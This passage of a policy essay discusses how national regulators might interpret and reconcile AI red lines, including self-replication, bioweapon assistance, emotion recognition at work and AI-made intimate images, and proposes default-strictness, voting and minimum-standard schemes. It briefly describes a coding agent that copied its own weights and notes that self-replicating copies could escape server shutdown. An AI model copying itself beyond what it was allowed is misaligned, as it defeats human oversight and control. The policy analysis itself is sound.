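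*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which such differences affected what companies had to do. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified its cyber capability as "High", which triggered extra safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts but triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold. Anthropic did restrict Mythos to selected organisations, according to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, although no rule required it to.

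Definitions of self-replication differ too. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a series of international meetings of scientists, rules out systems able to copy themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes creating new systems with similar or greater abilities. A testing report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), counts only a complete working replica, including the application code and the software it needs to run. The coding agent copied only its weights, which would cross the scientists' line but not meet the testers' definition.

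### Whether developers can choose their regulator

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) sceptically reports OpenAI's warning that regulatory arbitrage, a form of forum shopping, will drive AI development to countries with little oversight. Some governments invite such moves. ABC News' *Argentina’s Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven* (2026) reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, told an American business audience in October 2026, "We are not going to regulate artificial intelligence". But a Polish company planning a $3 billion data centre in Patagonia had yet to find a customer, and its representative talked about access to electricity rather than AI law.

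The largest American developers may be unable to leave the country. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could use export controls to keep their chips in the country and emergency powers to block their money. This seems right for a company with millions of chips. A small group that modifies a downloadable model needs far fewer and could more easily work abroad. Staying would also leave the largest developers subject to the judgement of one government, along with any political pressure it faces.

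Developers can give up a market more easily than they can move their laboratories. GovAI examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic up to May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in Britain, compared with the United States. The study tentatively identifies regulation, mainly data protection law, as the primary cause in 56 of 68 cases. The rest had causes such as a shortage of computing power.

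A strict regulator can sometimes set the rule worldwide, if making a separate version of a product for each market costs too much. Apple, for example, switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who model AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, doubt that European AI rules will have the same effect in the near future. A company that dislikes a rule can also evade it or leave the market.

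### Which prohibitions can tolerate disagreement

The danger of disagreement depends on whether the harm crosses borders, whether it is irreversible after a single breach, and whether the developer needs approval in every market.

| Prohibition | Harm crosses borders? | One breach irreversible? | Developer needs every market? | Room for different readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Yes | Possibly | No, one laboratory is enough | Very little |
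| Help with biological weapons | Yes | Yes, if an attack succeeds | No, one release may be enough | Very little |
| Emotion recognition at work | Rarely | Usually not | Only those where it sells | Considerable |
| AI-made intimate images | Often | Often, for the victim | No, a website can serve users abroad | Some, in borderline cases |

Self-replication is the clearest case for having every body interpret a red line the same way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that once a system can reliably replicate itself, shutting down servers no longer stops it. Barring the coding agent from one market would not prevent escaped copies from reaching that market.

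A ban on helping people make biological weapons is similar, although a company can withdraw its model if it hasn't published the weights. Nobody can recall a pathogen. Disagreement is also likely, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and knowledge, as the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* observes.

Anthropic has already faced this problem with its own rules. Anterola and colleagues report that, according to the company, a literal reading of its upper threshold for biological and chemical weapons would cover Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models. Anthropic rejected that reading because it did not match the risk the rule was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the wording. That may be sensible, but it shows how much a red line's scope depends on the interpreter when a developer applies its own rule.

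Mistakes about emotion recognition at work, by contrast, don't spread from one country to another. If Sweden wrongly allows the training headset, Swedish workers bear most of the harm until the authority changes its mind. If Denmark wrongly bans it, Danish companies lose a training tool.

For intimate images, countries need to agree that undressing a real person without consent is forbidden, but they can probably disagree about how much a bikini has to cover before the image breaks that rule. They need the shared ban because, as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out, a national regulator has no authority over a foreign provider that doesn't sell into its territory. A picture can also circulate long after a regulator stops the system that made it.

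### The strictest reading while a dispute is pending

For self-replication and biological weapons, the parties could agree that while they disagree about what the ban covers, they will all apply the strictest reading that any participating regulator has adopted in writing. In the coding agent's case, that would be the safety institute's reading, so the industry ministry could not clear the agent until the disagreement was resolved.

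The idea has a basis in the precautionary principle, but only in its strong form. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a strong version, under which governments should keep AI products off the market until they fully understand the potential harms. The weak version permits such restrictions but doesn't require them, so the ministry could decline to act. A treaty would therefore have to state the duty explicitly.

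Applying the strictest interpretation by default would stop many safe systems, because the strictest of ten estimates is usually too strict. If the default were permanent, the most cautious regulator would decide for everyone. A limit of perhaps 60 days would make the default tolerable. According to GovAI, Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the best-performing model.

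Requiring a second objection would prevent many false alarms. Suppose ten regulators judge independently, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe system. The chance that at least one objects is 40%, but the chance that at least two do is 9%. If each regulator would recognise a dangerous system 70% of the time, the chance that at least two object to it is above 99.9%. One objection could therefore trigger a pause of a few days while a second regulator examines the system.

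Requiring a second objection would also make abuse harder. A government might otherwise challenge a foreign model just before its release, to give its own companies time to catch up. The treaty could require the second objection to come from a country outside the first government's alliances. It could also require any government that invokes a strict reading to apply that reading immediately to its own developers.

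### What strictness costs

A strict reading can deprive a country of a technology's benefits without making the country much safer. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that strict, broad British rules on AI could do this. The risk is greatest where harm crosses borders and other countries remain permissive.

Strict interpretations may also drive states out of the agreement. A government that keeps having to stop products it considers safe may leave, and then no interpretation binds it. Ten countries with a limit of 95 may be safer than nine with a limit of 85 and a tenth with no limit.

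A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes terms meant to deter states from leaving. A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large clusters of AI chips. The treaty's commentary acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Such penalties could also discourage governments from joining.

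*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a temporary limit on computing power instead. During the first five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Governments may accept a strict rule more readily if they know when it will end, but a government that wants to escape the limit could block agreement on the conditions and wait for the limit to end.

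### Voting, minimum standards and technical rulings

As a permanent rule, a majority vote would prohibit fewer safe activities than the strictest reading. Bostrom and colleagues favour voting in many cases because it roughly follows the group's median estimate and so resists extreme ones. But the median is too permissive about half the time, so it is a poor basis for preventing a catastrophe. The parties could add a safety margin. In the ten-regulator example, a limit 0.74s below the median would be too high only about 2% of the time and would rule out about half as much safe activity as the strictest reading. If the regulators shared half the variance in their errors, the margin would have to be about 1.5s to give the same protection.

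Voting works best for numbers, but it can also settle some disputes over words. "Explicit" could be read as requiring one signature for all future updates, approval of a type of change, or approval of every change, and a vote could choose the middle one. Governments would still have to decide who votes. Countries without AI laboratories would bear the consequences of a disaster, so they have a good claim to take part. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding a country that intends to proceed whatever the result, since it asks others to make a sacrifice it refuses to make.

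Another option is a common minimum that countries or companies may exceed. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose requiring extra safeguards for any model that can complete the simulated network attack within a fixed computing budget. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have met that condition. The prohibition on biological weapons is among those that most need a common minimum, but Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a number for it.

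A minimum also needs enforcement against permissive countries. IDAIS would make access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. That would put pressure on developers that sell abroad, but not on a laboratory that sells nothing. Companies can also exploit differences between national rules above the minimum. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that companies may seek out the most lenient national sandbox, a scheme for testing AI under a regulator's supervision.

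A lead interpreter that acts quickly could settle technical terms before they cause a dispute. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, the head of a technical body could change the limits on training immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a council, initially just the United States and China, approved it. This stops one official from making permanent rules, but either government could end a tighter limit by withholding its approval. Keeping the tighter limit until a majority voted to lift it would be safer, though neither power is likely to accept being outvoted.

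The same draft bans training runs above 10^24 computing operations. A number leaves less room for interpretation than "capable", but the amount of computing is only a proxy for danger. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one participant warned that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. Regulators who agree on a precise number can therefore all make the same error. To find such errors, the draft treaty's technical body would test models trained within the limits, and it could lower the limits if smaller training runs began to produce dangerous systems.
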